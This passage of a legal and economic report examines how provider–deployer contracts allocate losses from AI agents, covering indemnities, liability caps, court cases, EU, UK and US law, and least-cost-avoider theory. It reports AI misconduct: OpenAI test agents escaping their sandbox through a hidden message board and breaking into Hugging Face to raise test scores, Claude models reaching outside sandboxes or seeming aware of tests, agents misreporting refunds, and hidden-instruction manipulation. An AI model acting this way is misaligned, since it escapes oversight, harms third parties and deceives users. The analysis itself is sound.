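Anthropic's copyright indemnity covers the claim, so Anthropic pays the $2.4 million and the company's lawyers, regardless of how much the company paid in fees. It doesn't pay the other $1.7 million. Anthropic disclaims any warranty of non-infringement in section L.2, so the copying by itself doesn't break a promise that would let the company sue for its own losses. The company recovers 59% of the total, compared with nothing or 6% for the cancelled bookings, although the harm to its business is the same size.

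That result depends on the indemnity's exclusions. Suppose the award covers 30 copied passages, 10 of which the agent took from guidebook files the company had uploaded. Anthropic could refuse to pay for those 10 under its exclusion for customer data. If each passage accounted for an equal part of the award, Anthropic would pay $1.6 million and the company would bear $2.5 million. A judgment may not divide so easily, and the two companies would then have to argue about the shares in a separate arbitration.

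### The same loss after a breach of the usage policy

In a third version of the case, the company also sells travel insurance and lets the agent refuse claims without a human reviewer, which Anthropic's usage policy forbids. The agent wrongly refuses some claims, including those of relatives whom travellers had named on their policies but who had signed no contract themselves. These relatives sue Anthropic and win $2.4 million. The company again has $1.7 million of other losses.

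As with the warehouse robot, section K.2 makes the company pay the whole $4.1 million judgment, with no cap, plus Anthropic's defence costs. Anthropic could also claim up to $240,000 for its own losses, such as the cost of investigating the breach, so the company's bill could reach $4.34 million before lawyers' fees.

If the company had employed a qualified reviewer who still missed the errors, it would not have breached that rule. Anthropic would then have had to rely on the part of K.2 that covers inputs, and if that failed, Anthropic would have had to pay the $2.4 million itself. Employing a reviewer could therefore save the company $2.4 million even if the reviewer prevented no wrongful refusals, provided the company kept records showing that the review was genuine.

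The company's best defence after a breach is the exception in section K.3 for Anthropic's own misconduct. For example, if the relatives won partly because Anthropic had broken a consumer protection statute, the company could ask the arbitrator to make Anthropic pay part of the judgment itself.

The case is harder if the company broke the policy in a way that had nothing to do with the harm. Suppose the agent that cancelled the hotel rooms had also failed to tell customers it was an AI. The guests' claims concern the same agent, so Anthropic could argue that they are "related to" a prohibited use. A court or arbitrator might well require a closer connection, since the missing notice did not cause the cancellations.

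### An application vendor in the middle

In the last version, the travel company buys a ready-made refund agent from an application vendor for $60,000 a year. The vendor pays Anthropic $240,000 a year to serve all its clients, and the vendor's own contracts also cap its liability at 12 months' fees. The agent again cancels the wrong bookings, and the outsiders sue the travel company.

If the vendor broke a promise, the travel company can recover at most $60,000, or 1.5% of its $4.1 million loss. If the vendor's contract contains a disclaimer like Docker's, the travel company recovers nothing. The vendor may have a claim against Anthropic, but only for the $60,000 it paid out. The other $180,000 under Anthropic's cap doesn't help the travel company, which has no contract with Anthropic. For a loss this large, the cap in the deployer's own contract limits its recovery, even if the provider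 has agreed to a higher cap with the vendor.

The travel company could try suing Anthropic for negligence instead. It never agreed to Anthropic's cap, so its claim would have no contractual limit unless the vendor's contract passed that cap on. But the loss is purely financial, so courts would be as reluctant to allow the claim as they would the furniture shop's, and this route may exist only in theory. A court could change the result most by allowing it, because a successful claim might cover far more than $240,000.

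If one defect in the model affects all the vendor's clients at once, the vendor could owe them a full year's revenue. With 20 clients paying $60,000 a year each, that is $1.2 million. The vendor could recover at most $240,000 from Anthropic, which leaves a gap of $960,000. When a vendor buys from one provider and both caps are set at a year's fees, the gap equals the vendor's yearly revenue minus what it pays for the model. A vendor with a healthy margin is therefore more exposed than one that barely covers its model costs, although it also has more money to pay with.

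The gap between what the vendor owes and what it can recover widens if it agrees to a higher cap to win a large client. Suppose it promises the travel company a cap of $1 million, then breaks its warranty that the agent will cancel only the client's bookings. It owes the company $1 million, assuming at least that much of the loss is direct. It can recover at most $240,000 from Anthropic, and only if Anthropic also broke a promise. A vendor should therefore check each warranty it gives against its supplier's promises before negotiating the cap.

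The gap can be even larger when claims move down the chain from the provider to its customers. Suppose the travel company uses the vendor's agent to refuse insurance claims without a reviewer, and the relatives again win $2.4 million from Anthropic. Section K.2 covers violations by the customer's users, so Anthropic can recover the full $2.4 million from the vendor. If the vendor's contract caps the travel company's liability at $60,000, the vendor bears $2.34 million for a breach it did not commit. Requiring clients to follow the provider's usage policy, as Docker does, gives the vendor a claim when a client breaks it, but that claim will cover the loss only if the client's liability for the breach has no cap or a very high one.

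A copyright indemnity can also fail to protect companies further down the chain. If the publisher sues the travel company, the company can recover the $2.4 million only if the vendor has given it an indemnity that covers output. The vendor might then expect Anthropic to reimburse it, but K.1 covers third-party claims that the customer's use or output infringes someone's rights, and the travel company is demanding payment under a contract. The vendor could argue that this demand still rests on the publisher's allegation of infringement. K.1's wording doesn't settle the question, so a vendor that indemnifies its clients should get Anthropic's written agreement that its indemnity extends to them.

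### The results compared

The table shows illustrative results for a total loss of $4.1 million. Some statutes override disclaimers and caps, which could improve the travel company's position in several rows.

| Version of the case | Most the travel company can recover | Left with the travel company | Where a court or arbitrator could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error, no broken promise | Nothing | $4.1 million | Whether Anthropic was negligent |
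| Agent error, broken promise or negligence proved | $240,000 (6%) | $3.86 million | Which 12 months of fees count |
| Agent error, outsiders sue Anthropic | Nothing | $1.7 million or $4.1 million | Whether the claims relate to the company's inputs |
| Copyright claim | $2.4 million (59%) | $1.7 million | Whether an exclusion applies, and to how much of the award |
| Breach of the usage policy, outsiders sue Anthropic | Nothing | $4.1 million, plus Anthropic's defence costs | Whether Anthropic's own violation of law contributed |
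| Vendor in the middle, vendor broke a promise | $60,000 (1.5%) | $4.04 million | Whether the company can sue Anthropic for negligence without a cap |
| Vendor in the middle, disclaimer like Docker's | Nothing | $4.1 million | Whether the disclaimer is enforceable |

The rows with a cap depend heavily on the price of the model, which has little to do with how much damage the agent can cause. If the travel company switched to a cheaper Claude model that did the same work for $60,000 a year, the most it could recover for the cancelled bookings would eventually fall from $240,000 to $60,000. The agent would still have access to the same reservation system and could cancel just as many rooms. A company that negotiates a lower price should therefore ask for a fixed dollar cap, so that the lower price doesn't reduce the amount it can recover.

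## Checking what the law lets the contract shift

A contract binds only the companies that signed it, so the guests whose rooms the travel company's agent cancelled can still sue the travel company, Anthropic or both. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz as saying that allocations of responsibility between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators".

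An indemnity only determines who repays whom after a claim is paid. Suppose the guests win $2.4 million from Anthropic, and an arbitrator later finds that the travel company's indemnity covers the claim. Anthropic still has to pay the guests. It can then demand the money from the travel company, but if the travel company has only $1 million, Anthropic bears the other $1.4 million.

A deployer therefore needs to know whether a statute or ruling helps the injured person and whether it changes how the deployer and the provider share the cost. Most of the law so far does only the first.

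### A deployer that blamed its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied, but got no refund.

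Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. On 14 February 2024 Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

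Air Canada also relied on its tariff, which sets out its terms for passengers, but it did not file the relevant part, so Rivers found the defence unproven. Another company might do better if it filed a clear term. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. So if a provider's contract makes a shop responsible for checking outputs, the shop can't assume that its shoppers must check them too.

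The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline's defence was thin. The decision also does not mention who supplied the chatbot. If a vendor supplied it, Air Canada could probably recover the money only under its contract with that vendor.

### Suits that reach past the deployer

Workday sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform and sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let several claims in *Mobley v. Workday* proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent. Under that theory, PYMNTS notes, the vendor could be directly liable, and not only the employer. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether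 Workday discriminated.

A contract that made employers responsible for hiring decisions would not defeat an applicant's claim against Workday, though it might require an employer to repay Workday later. The theory works only under discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, so the hotel guests could not use it.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued both the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app and Google in 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing terms, so no court decided whether either company was liable. The preliminary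 ruling still gives other claimants an argument for suing the company that supplied a model as well as the company that built the app.

Providers that run their own products can also face claims from a platform their agent enters, whatever their users have agreed about responsibility for the agent. PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts. The users had asked it to log in, but Amazon had not authorised the access. Perplexity had appealed by June.

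State governments have sued as well. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 for negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, and it wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A liability cap in OpenAI's customer contracts does not limit these claims.

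### The break-in at Hugging Face

Each of these products had customers or users who could share the responsibility under a contract. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The fullest sequence of events is in a legal complaint that Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises and that draws largely on reports by OpenAI and the evaluator METR:

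- OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that it uses in released products to stop high-risk hacking.
- The agents were supposed to have no internet access, only an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. They turned it into a hidden message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and took administrator control of it on 26 June.
- OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The agents quickly built a new message board.
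- On 10 and 11 July they used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers. They reached administrator level on several of its systems in under 13 hours.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, looking for data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

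No deployer had chosen the agents' instructions or accepted a usage policy, so no customer owed OpenAI an indemnity. OpenAI's disclaimers did not apply either, because they protect it only from customers' claims, and Hugging Face was not a customer in the test. Either OpenAI or Hugging Face bore the loss, depending on whether anyone brought a successful claim under general law.

Hugging Face has not sued over the attack, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law. It seeks an injunction against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no ruling had been reported by early December.

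LASST has two difficult points to prove. The first is that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. This argument has some support, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. The second is that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the computer crime law requires. LASST cites a new California statute that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI acted autonomously, but this does not prove what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July may be better evidence, if LASST can show that the company understood how the agents had compromised the tool.

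California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, claims that a state can bring without being injured itself. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

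Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The case has only just begun, so the complaint's claims are still allegations.

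Either suit could give OpenAI a reason to spend more on containment, but neither seeks compensation for Hugging Face. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not, for "structural reasons". An outsider's right to sue does less to make a provider careful if the outsider is unlikely to use it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its autumn 2026 share-offering documents that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over the actions of rogue agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported that customers and users could bring such claims.

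A liability cap is unenforceable if a court refuses to apply it to the customer who signed the contract. Even an enforceable cap is inadequate if the claim comes from someone who never signed, or if thousands of customers each claim up to their own limit. A deployer can use the risk of unenforceability when negotiating with Anthropic, and the rest of this section covers when that risk arises.

The prospectus also listed questions that the law has not settled. One is whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, which affects whether strict product liability applies. Another is when an agent's action binds the company that deployed it. For example, if a travel company's agent promises a guest a free week in a hotel, the company may or may not be bound by a contract.

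In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports that risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's public filing of 26 October. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk because omitting one can expose them to shareholder suits. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects to lose such claims, though it is better evidence that its lawyers could not assure investors that the caps would hold.

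Free Press Journal also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for an unforeseen result. Under Docker's contract, the user is already responsible in that case. Ferguson's doubts do not change the contract, although they may encourage a customer to challenge it.

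### What each statute overrides

The table separates laws that protect injured people from laws that a deployer can use against its provider.

| Law | Clauses it overrides | What it leaves in place | Does it help with losses between businesses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Any limit on an injured person's claim under the Directive | Indemnities and most caps between companies | No |
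| EU AI Act | No disclaimer, cap or indemnity | The agreed division of losses | Only indirectly, through information duties |
| California Civil Code section 1714.46 | None; it removes a defence in court | All contract terms | Slightly, since a business can also be the plaintiff |
| California Civil Code section 1668 | Exclusions and caps for fraud, wilful injury and some violations of law | Caps on ordinary breach of contract | Yes |
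| UK Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 | Exclusions for death or injury caused by negligence; unreasonable exclusions and caps in standard terms | Reasonable caps; indemnities for an outsider's claim | Yes, if the Act applies to the contract |
| UK Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Unfair terms in consumer contracts | Terms between businesses | No |
| US unconscionability rules | Extremely one-sided terms that the weaker party had no real chance to refuse | Most terms between businesses | Yes, but businesses seldom win |
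| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | Waivers and unreasonable limits in contracts with deployers | Reasonable limits | Probably |

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The 1985 directive it replaces already barred manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract. The important change for AI is that software, including cloud software, now clearly counts as a product and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer.

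Suppose the furniture shop's warehouse is in Lyon, and a defect in the model contributed to the robot hitting the delivery driver. The driver could claim from Anthropic as the maker of a defective component. The driver could also claim from the shop, which may count as a manufacturer because it built the control system for its own use. Each would owe the driver the full amount. Under Article 15, neither could use a contract term to reduce that amount.

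Article 15 protects only the injured person. If Anthropic pays the driver, it can still seek repayment from the shop under the customer's indemnity, unless national law restricts that clause. The Directive makes it easier for the driver to collect, but it gives Anthropic a reason to fix the model mainly where the indemnity does not apply or the shop cannot pay.

Article 14 lets a company that has compensated the injured person seek repayment from other liable companies, in accordance with national law. The Directive expressly lets a manufacturer waive this right in one case, by agreement with a small software supplier (generally one with fewer than 50 staff) whose component it integrates. A start-up selling a navigation component to a robot maker could use this rule, but Anthropic and OpenAI are far too large. National law determines whether their caps and disclaimers limit what a manufacturer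 can recover from them.

The Directive covers only some of the losses an agent can cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or damage to property used only for business. A shopper may have a claim if an agent deletes their family photographs, but the Directive gives no claim to the travel company if the agent deletes its customer database, or to a stranger whose hotel room the agent cancels.

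The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for that product. A deployer using an exempt open-source model could therefore owe the whole amount and have no recourse against the model's maker.

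A directive takes effect through national legislation, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for that legislation. Readers should check the relevant country's act before relying on any of these rules. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive itself against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but they could not rewrite that law.

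### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which regulators enforce, mainly sets safety duties and does not say who compensates whom. It also uses "provider" differently from this report. The Act's term covers any company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which may be an application vendor rather than the company that trained the model.

Article 25 determines who has a provider's duties for a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or lending. A deployer that turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on those duties, because it has changed the system's purpose. A company that only puts its own name on an existing high-risk system also becomes the provider, but in that case the Act lets it and the original provider allocate the duties differently by contract.

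The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, with exceptions for some open-source models. If the documentation describes something the model failed to do, it could help a deployer recover a loss, particularly if the contract warrants that the service matches its documentation. The Act itself does not create that warranty.

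In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a stronger rule, which would have made certain unfair terms unenforceable when a company imposed them on a small business or start-up supplying components for a high-risk system. The final Act left this out, so a small vendor has to rely on national contract law. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI.

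The original Act applied most of the high-risk duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A deployer should confirm the date in the current consolidated text before promising a customer that it complies.

### California's two rules

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers providers, vendors and deployers, so Air Canada's argument would fail in California whichever of them made it.

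Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their conduct did not cause it, or that someone else was partly at fault. This may be why California's complaint against OpenAI stresses foreseeability.

The rule gives the travel company little help against Anthropic. If the company sued for negligence over the cancelled bookings, Anthropic could not blame the model's autonomy, but it could still rely on its disclaimer and liability cap.

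Section 1668 of the same code, which is much older, prevents parties from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a sauce company accused its manufacturer of trying to copy its product and take its main customer. Their contract limited damages. The California Supreme Court held that section 1668 applies to such limits as well as to complete exclusions, so the limit could not protect the manufacturer from liability for wilful injury. The court added that parties can still limit damages for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one.

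Anthropic's cap has no written exception for wilful misconduct, but section 1668 in effect adds one for customers whose contract is under California law. Careless testing would not trigger that exception, and the $240,000 cap would probably still apply to an ordinary negligence claim. Whether it would apply to gross negligence is less certain. California courts generally refuse to enforce a complete release from liability for gross negligence, but the leading case concerned a child who drowned at a city-run camp, and courts may treat a cap between two companies differently.

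California law may also narrow the customer's indemnity. Courts there generally expect clear wording before they make one party pay for the other's active negligence. If the hotel guests sued Anthropic and proved that it had tested the model carelessly, the travel company could argue that its general promise to cover claims related to its inputs did not clearly cover Anthropic's negligence.

### UK and US controls on unfair terms

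The UK Unfair Contract Terms Act gives businesses more protection than any of the EU rules above. Under section 2, a company cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Under section 3, a company that contracts on its own standard terms can exclude or limit its liability for breach only if the term is reasonable. If the term caps liability at a fixed sum, the court must consider the company's resources and whether it could have bought insurance, under section 11.

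*St Albans City and District Council v. International Computers Ltd* (1996) shows how a reasonableness test can make a liability cap in a software contract unenforceable. The council bought software to administer a local tax. An error overstated the number of taxpayers, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The supplier's standard terms capped its liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, noting that the supplier had £50 million of insurance and the stronger bargaining position. The Court of Appeal upheld that finding.

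A small deployer that accepted a provider's standard cap could make a similar argument. But in *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the contract price because two experienced companies with roughly equal bargaining power had negotiated the terms. A large deployer that bargained over price and liability would find it harder to challenge the cap. Either deployer would still have to prove a breach or negligence.

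The Act restricts indemnities much less. In *Thompson v. T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man working at a quarry. The man's widow won damages from the hire company, which then recovered the money from the quarry operator under the hire contract. The Court of Appeal allowed this because section 2 protects victims, and the widow had already received her damages in full. A provider could cite the same reasoning to make a deployer reimburse it for damages it paid to an injured outsider.

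A British deployer first needs to check which country's law governs its contract. If the parties choose foreign law, the Act applies only in limited cases, for instance where the provider imposed that choice mainly to avoid the Act. If the parties choose English law for a contract that foreign law would otherwise govern, the controls described here do not apply. Consumers have broader protection under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which makes unfair terms unenforceable and sets quality standards for paid digital content.

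Most US states have no general test of reasonableness for contracts between businesses, but courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. This usually requires both an unfair bargaining process and an extremely one-sided result. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, presumes that it is unconscionable to exclude damages for personal injury from consumer goods, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses. Courts also disagree on when the Code covers software, and access to a model over the internet resembles a service more than a sale. A furniture shop that clicked to accept a liability cap of one year's fees would probably be bound by it.

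A bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would address the contract between provider and deployer more directly. It would create federal product liability for AI systems. As introduced, it would also bar developers' contracts with deployers from including terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from the system. A court would have to decide whether a cap of 12 months' fees was unreasonable when the agent could cause losses many times larger.

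Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would move liability in the opposite direction. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems for clients, provided the developers publish specified information about those systems. A patient harmed by a wrong recommendation might then have a claim only against the doctor, even if the defect was in the model. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first.

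## Deciding which party can prevent a failure most cheaply

The law mostly lets businesses divide losses by contract. Whether that division is sensible depends on which company could have prevented the failure most cheaply. The answer varies with the kind of failure, and often both companies could have helped prevent it.

### Calabresi's test

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea of the least-cost avoider in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) turned it into a test that courts could apply.

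American courts already had a test for negligence, named after Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it prevented. Suppose a $30,000 approval step would have cut the travel company's yearly chance of losing $4.1 million from 2% to 1%. That would have prevented $41,000 of expected loss, so leaving the step out was negligent. Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss a reverse version, in which the injurer pays unless the victim could have avoided the accident for less than it cost. Under both tests, the court has to estimate the costs and probabilities itself.

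Their own test requires less of the court, which decides only which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party bears the loss even if it was careful, so it has a reason to find and pay for every precaution that costs less than the accidents it would prevent.

A deployer can apply the same test to a contract before anything goes wrong, but when the contract covers an agent, the two companies often need to combine what they know to do the full calculation. Anthropic may know how often its model misreads ambiguous notices, while the travel company knows that one misread notice can cancel thousands of rooms.

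### When both parties should take care

Looking for a least-cost avoider means choosing one party, but many accidents are cheapest to prevent when both parties take precautions. The economist Steven Shavell analysed such accidents in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

The aim, as a Harvard primer called *Legal Theory* puts it, is to minimise the combined cost of injuries and precautions. For an agent, let *x* be the provider's yearly spending on prevention, *y* the deployer's, *p*(*x*, *y*) the chance of a failure and *L* the loss. The best levels of spending are those that make

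*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L*

as small as possible. Each party should keep spending until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, given what the other party already does. If the deployer bears all of *L*, it has a reason to choose *y* well, but the provider gains nothing under the contract from raising *x*.

Shavell shows that two kinds of rule can make both parties careful. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it failed to take due care, so it takes care. The victim bears any other losses, so it takes care too. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, the injurer pays for every accident unless the victim was careless, so both have a reason to be careful.

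The copyright indemnities resemble the second rule, because the provider pays as long as the customer kept the filters on. For agent errors, Anthropic's published terms are much closer to no liability, apart from a capped and uncertain negligence claim.

Shavell's result depends on courts being able to tell who took due care, which the paper assumes for simplicity. An arbitrator could easily check whether the travel company required approval for cancellations, but would find it far harder to decide whether Anthropic had trained its model on enough ambiguous notices. A negligence rule may therefore work better on deployers than on providers.

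The amount of risky activity matters too. Shavell explains that a careful injurer under a negligence rule pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so will continue the activity as long as it brings any personal benefit. A provider in that position would have no reason to discourage customers from giving agents dangerous tasks, whereas a deployer that bears its own losses has a reason to assign fewer of them. Shavell found no liability rule that leads both parties to choose the right amount of activity, which is one argument for leaving some of the loss with deployers even when the model is at fault.

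### Six ways an agent can fail

The table applies this to the common failures. The last column is a starting point for a typical business agent, and an unusual agent may need a different answer.

| Failure | Provider's precautions | Deployer's precautions | Who has the information | Who can usually prevent it more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction: the agent takes a storm notice to cover the wrong hotels | Train and test on ambiguous documents | Test on its own notices; stop the agent after a set number of cancellations | Provider: general error rates. Deployer: the cost of an error | Provider for how often it happens, deployer for how much it costs |
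| False statement: the agent invents a refund rule | Train the model to invent less and admit doubt | Supply the current policy; check answers against it | Deployer, if the fact concerns its own business | Deployer for its own policies, provider for general knowledge |
| Manipulation by hostile text: a complaint contains a hidden instruction | Train resistance; filter known attacks | Keep passwords away from the agent; limit payments | Provider: attacks on many customers. Deployer: which text comes from strangers | Both |
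| Action beyond authority: the agent opens another company's bookings | Train the model to respect limits | Restrict access; state the limits in writing | Deployer: what it authorised. Provider: how the model behaves at a limit | Deployer, with the provider's training as a second defence |
| Deception of the user: the agent reports a refund it never made | Train and test for honesty | Compare reports with payment records; give no misleading instructions | Mostly the provider | Provider, unless the deployer's instructions caused it |
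| Wrong use case: a general chatbot decides insurance claims | Publish test results and known weaknesses | Choose another tool; run a trial first | Deployer: the use. Provider: the weaknesses | Deployer, if the provider has disclosed the weaknesses |

Air Canada's chatbot illustrates the second row. The correct bereavement policy was on the airline's website, so the airline could check an answer at little cost, while the maker of a general model could not have known the rule. A provider can still make invented answers rarer for everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 and is markedly less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

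Responsibility for deception is harder to assign because either company can cause it. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, that model was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) that told it to assert something it knew to be false. The deployer can prevent this at no cost by leaving out the instruction. But customers usually can't see the system prompt, so training the model to refuse protects them from a dishonest deployer, which the deployer's own precautions can't do.

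### What a provider can change by training

The best evidence on training concerns agents that act beyond their authority. Agents often work in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports an Anthropic evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios in which Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside its sandbox 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Deployers could not have made that change to the model because they cannot retrain Claude.

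Deployers can adopt such a change cheaply once the provider has made it. Anthropic released the new model on 9 November at a lower price than its predecessor, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For a deployer with access, the main expense of switching would have been retesting its agent.

The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use than in the tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its real behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic is unsure why its newer models improved, according to a Chinese news report (Yang, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). Training on respecting boundaries may have helped. Without knowing which change worked, Anthropic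 could hardly say what the precaution cost, and a court would find it even harder.

Some of the burden of a provider's precautions falls on deployers. Fable, the widely available version of the model, has filters that block risky cybersecurity and biology requests but can also stop legitimate work. Pogorelec reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If that is right, Anthropic reduced this burden without weakening protection, which no customer could have done for itself.

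### What a deployer can change without retraining

A second Anthropic test suggests that deployers can also do a lot to prevent failures. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful, such as a password or a file, just outside. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and the scenarios were designed to encourage escapes, so the results do not measure how often escapes happen in real use.

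Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from "misaligned use", which is using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Faisal gives misaligned-use rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Those newer models still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. A travel company's agent might similarly open another agency's bookings but do nothing with them, which could still be a privacy breach.

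O'Rahilly and Kaviani then tried measures that need no retraining:

- A system prompt that named the type of sandbox and set out six rules made each model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. One rule was to stop and say so if the task needed something the agent had not been given.
- A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox cut reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points.
- Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check on an agent's actions, reviewed them before they ran.

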